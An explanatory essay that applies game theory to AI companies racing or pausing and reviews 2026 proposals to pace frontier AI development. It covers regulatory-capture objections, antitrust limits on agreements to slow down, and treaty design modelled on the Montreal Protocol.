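Racing alone might have a payoff of 5 instead of 3, perhaps because a short lead would let a company automate its research and stay ahead permanently. Racing would then have a higher payoff whatever the rival does (5 instead of 4, or 2 instead of 0). Both companies would race and get 2, although both would get 4 if they both paused. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described the companies' position that way. Assurance that the rival will pause doesn't help in this case, because a company certain of this would still race.

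A penalty for racing can change this. If the penalty is above 1, a lone racer gets less than 4, so joint pausing becomes stable. Joint racing is also stable until the penalty exceeds 2, at which point pausing is best whatever the rival does. The penalty must be higher if racers might not be caught.

Repeating the choice can replace a penalty. If the companies face the same choice many times, a company that races today gains 1 but may lose 2 in every later round, once its rival stops pausing. Pausing is then worth it if the chance of another round is always at least one third. But this fails if the first company to race wins for good, or if nobody notices that it is racing.

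### The pacing proposals of 2026

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to help build tools to slow AI development if that ever became necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reported 1,134 signatories on the first day, including Anthropic's Dario Amodei. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) reported 1,324 a few days later.

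The signatories wrote of "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". Pausing alone is the worst outcome in both versions of the game, so this pressure could arise in either, whether the companies need assurance or penalties. None of the signatories promised to pause. Mowshowitz argues in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that it will be too late to cooperate if nobody has already laid the groundwork. The game supports this, because a company about to pull ahead has little reason to agree to a penalty for doing so.

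On 12 September Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, with a three-step plan. Companies would admit outside evaluators, democratic governments would work with industry to govern the pace of AI, and the United States would try to coordinate with China on safety while keeping its export controls. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceX's AI business backed the general idea the same day. Parekh (2026), in *'All Together Now' in AI*, also lists Microsoft's Satya Nadella as a supporter and notes that Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells most AI chips, had dissented two days earlier.

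Six companies then signed an accord at the White House on 29 September. It covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*), but it is voluntary and creates no binding rules (Kanchwala, 2026, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*).

In Part 2 of the essay, published on 30 November, Amodei turned to legislation. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, sets out the proposals:

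- Companies would assess the risks whenever they begin to train a frontier model or use one internally, and disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test the models. The government could block a release, a training run or internal use if the risk to the public was unacceptable.
- Evaluators inside each company would have "roughly employee-like access" to its safety practices.
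- A much stronger model would have to wait before helping to build its successors.
- The law would also moderate how fast AI abilities advance across the industry.

These measures change the game in different ways. Evaluators inside a rival can provide assurance by confirming that it has paused. The power to block a model acts as a penalty, because a company that races may be unable to use what it builds. The waiting period reduces what a racer can gain from a short lead. In a passage that Stanton quotes, Amodei describes the problem in the six-company example, arguing that a single company breaking ranks could endanger everyone, even if most of the others operate safely.

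The wait would last 60 to 90 days, according to *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026). It would restrain rapid self-improvement far more than ordinary development. Suppose a company takes 120 days to build each model and needs the previous model's help to start. A 60-day wait would reduce its output from about three models a year to two. If AI cut the building time to 30 days, the same wait would reduce output from twelve models a year to four. Even a company that could build a model instantly would be limited to six a year. Anthropic already observes its own 14-day wait, but that would still allow eight models a year if each took 30 days to build.

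OpenAI published its own appeal, *People must remain in control of the future*, on the day of Amodei's second essay. In it, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. VandeHei and Allen report that companies would have to prove their safeguards before crossing each new threshold. Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis endorsed a global pact on human control, and Microsoft's head of AI, Mustafa Suleyman, called for regulation that week.

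So much agreement is encouraging, but it is weak evidence that any of these companies would slow down without a law. In both versions of the game, a company gains when its rival has to pause. Eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay, Congress had passed nothing. Democrats will control both chambers from January, but Steven Cohen of Columbia University told Stanton that the administration would veto any regulation.

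### The regulatory capture objection

David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry's leading companies shape the rules to suit themselves. He argued that large laboratories can absorb the fixed costs but the many businesses with small custom models cannot. In October he had made a similar complaint about a bill that he said Anthropic had written, warning that its threshold of 10²⁵ operations would eventually cover far smaller companies (24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026).

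Fixed compliance costs favour large companies. A cost of $20 million a year is 0.1% of revenue for a company that earns $20 billion and 20% for one that earns $100 million. But an exemption for smaller companies can remove most of this effect. SB 53 imposes its full duties only on companies with revenue above $500 million, so the same $20 million would be less than 4% of revenue for any of them. Sacks is right that a fixed compute threshold covers more companies as computing power gets cheaper, which is a good reason to combine it with a revenue or spending threshold.

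Supporters of regulation have two other replies. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates also worry about small models, especially ones that anyone can download and alter. That is a reason to regulate some small developers, though the rules might burden them. In *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'*, Kahn (2026) responded to an earlier attack by Sacks by arguing that plenty of industries thrive under safety regulation. This addresses the fear that rules would ruin the industry, but not that they would protect its current leaders.

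Dave Karpf, a scholar of political communication, distrusts Amodei's motives too but wants more government regulation. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when it proposed a slowdown. A limit on everyone's pace could protect its lead. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he adds that Amodei compared outside evaluators to bank supervisors, who have influence only because serious government penalties back them up. Without such penalties, an evaluator who sees a company racing can do little more than report it. Amodei's November plan partly addresses this, since it would let the government block models.

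Sacks also argued in September that companies don't need Washington's permission to slow down, according to *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (Bolt, 2026). The pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic showed that this is true of a company acting alone, but it is much less clear for companies that want to act together.

### Why an agreement to slow down may be illegal

The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. American courts are especially strict with competitors who agree to fix prices or limit output, and usually refuse to consider whether the agreement did any good. They could see a pact among AI companies to develop models more slowly as a limit on output.

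Safety is a poor defence in antitrust cases. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned its members from competing on price. The society argued that price competition would lead to cheap, dangerous buildings, but the court held that a belief that competition itself is harmful cannot justify restricting it. There is some sense in this strictness, because companies that are allowed to coordinate on safety might agree to weaken it. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the largest American carmakers of agreeing to delay pollution controls, and they settled the case.

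Four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei's first essay. They argue that the executives' public replies to the essay amounted to an illegal agreement that would reduce what customers get for their money. They also cite the employees' July letter (Huamani, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026). They don't object to a company slowing down by itself or to companies asking the government for regulation (Fortune, *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws*, 2026).

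The claim seems weak on the facts reported so far. Similar behaviour by competitors is not enough without an agreement, and the executives endorsed a general idea without publicly settling on a speed, a date or a model. The subscribers would also have to show that they lost something. But courts can infer an agreement from conduct, and a losing defendant owes three times the damage. In the first version of the game, an expected legal cost of more than 1 would reduce the payoff for pausing together from 4 to below 3. Racing would then be best whatever the rival did, so the threat of a lawsuit can turn an assurance game into a prisoner's dilemma.

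The government could remove this obstacle in three ways. The quickest is a waiver, which Amodei requested for safety talks between companies. But a Justice Department promise not to sue would not stop private plaintiffs such as these subscribers. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an exemption "a ruse".

Guidance would clarify what antitrust law already allows companies to do. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission announced that sharing information about cyber threats was unlikely to break antitrust law, and they could publish similar guidance on sharing information about dangerous test results and escaped models. Guidance would help less with an agreement on the speed of development, since it cannot make an unlawful agreement lawful.

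Legislation is the slowest option but would have the greatest effect. Congress could protect a supervised agreement from antitrust claims, as it did with the Defense Production Act, which federal officials used in 2020 to let competing companies coordinate supplies of medical equipment. It could also order every company to slow down and penalize any that raced, which would make an agreement unnecessary. Companies can safely ask for such a law together, because courts have protected joint lobbying from antitrust claims since 1961.

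### From summit pledges to treaties

An American law would not bind a Chinese laboratory working in China, so the same competition would continue between states. The pledge that companies made at Seoul in 2024 did not change this, because companies cannot make treaties and the signatories described their commitments as voluntary. Governments issued a separate declaration there, but a joint statement by governments is legally binding only if they intend it to be.

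The next attempt may come in 2027, when Britain chairs the G20 group of large economies. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, has proposed a Manchester Compact that would call for human intervention, incident reporting and independent safety checks, according to EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026). Unless governments make it a treaty, it will have no more legal force than the Seoul declaration. It may also lack American support. Hits Radio's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments* reported that President Trump told the United Nations in September that he would resist attempts to rein in what he calls "super intelligence".

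A treaty creates duties that outlast the government that accepted them. It usually obliges each state to pass laws that bind its own companies, and if one party commits a serious breach, the others may suspend their own obligations. But most treaties let a party leave after giving notice, and no world police force can make a powerful state comply. In the United States, ratification also needs a two-thirds vote in the Senate.

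The Biological Weapons Convention has banned biological weapons since 1975 but has no inspectors to check compliance. The Soviet Union helped draft it, joined, and then secretly ran the largest biological weapons programme in history. Rivals who suspect this kind of cheating lose the assurance they need to pause.

A treaty on AI would have to verify at least three things: where the advanced chips are, whether anyone is using them for a forbidden training run, and whether companies are using new models to build stronger ones before the agreed wait ends. Inspectors could make most progress on the first. Suppose each chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, roughly what Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, manages in practice. To finish a run of 10²⁶ operations in 90 days would take

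10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴ × 90 × 86,400) ≈ 32,000 chips.

That is a large data centre, and its power supply and cooling would be hard to hide. A run of 10²⁵ operations would need only about 3,200 chips, and newer chips reduce both numbers. Inspectors would also struggle to tell from outside whether a data centre is training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions. To check the waiting period, they would need access to the companies' records, as would the evaluators Amodei proposes. Governments might fear that foreign inspectors would steal secrets.

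Britain's AI Security Institute said that current safety methods have "significant limitations", according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). A treaty that requires every model to be safe would therefore be even harder to verify than one that limits chips or training runs.

### The Montreal Protocol

The most successful treaty of this general kind is the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer. The layer shields the earth from ultraviolet light, and in 1974 two chemists warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy it. States agreed on the protocol in 1987, and every member of the United Nations has since joined.

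The negotiators designed the Protocol to take effect only after at least eleven ratifications, from parties that together accounted for two thirds of the world's 1986 consumption of the chemicals it controlled. A country could therefore ratify without fear of having to cut its use of CFCs while the countries that used most of them made no cuts.

The Montreal Protocol also penalised countries that stayed out. Members had to stop buying CFCs from non-members, and later stopped selling to them too. As more countries joined, those outside had fewer trading partners left, so the penalty grew. The economist Scott Barrett has argued that once enough countries had joined, these trade limits made joining the better choice for the rest. Developing countries also got ten extra years to comply and, from 1990, money for the transition, which made joining more attractive to them.

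Members can also make the Protocol stricter without negotiating a new treaty. To cover a new chemical, they need an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. But they can tighten the schedule for a listed chemical by an "adjustment". If they cannot agree unanimously, a two-thirds vote can be enough, subject to further voting conditions. The adjustment binds every member about six months later, including those that voted against it. The original text required only a 50% cut in the main CFCs. In 1990 members adjusted this to a complete phase-out by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the date forward to 1996 for developed countries.

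A treaty on AI could copy this by putting its compute threshold and waiting period in a schedule that members can adjust. That would help keep the threshold up to date, but governments might refuse to join if a vote could later impose stricter limits on their companies.

### Where the comparison fails

Cutting CFCs was much easier to agree on than limiting AI. Chemical companies could develop substitutes and sell them, so a ban also created a market. A company that gives up a more capable model has nothing equivalent to sell. The US and Chinese governments also see a military advantage in leading AI, whereas governments saw none in producing CFCs.

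Cheating on CFCs also leaves evidence in the air. In 2018 scientists found that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for several years, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. The emissions fell after the discovery. A secret training run releases nothing that a foreign monitoring station could measure this way. The ozone layer could also survive a few years of cheating by some factories, but if a single uncontrolled AI could cause a catastrophe, an AI treaty would have to catch nearly every serious violation in time.

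The Protocol's trade limits are the hardest part to copy. Anyone can send a model's weights across a border over the internet, so members could not keep AI from a holdout the way they kept CFCs. Chips are a better target, because they are physical goods and few companies can make the best ones. But the United States already restricts their sale to China, and Amodei wants to keep those restrictions while seeking an agreement on safety. If China is denied chips whether it pauses or races, access to chips gives it no reason to pause. To use chips as the Protocol used trade, the United States would have to offer to sell them to China if it joined and complied, and so give up some of the lead that the restrictions are meant to protect.
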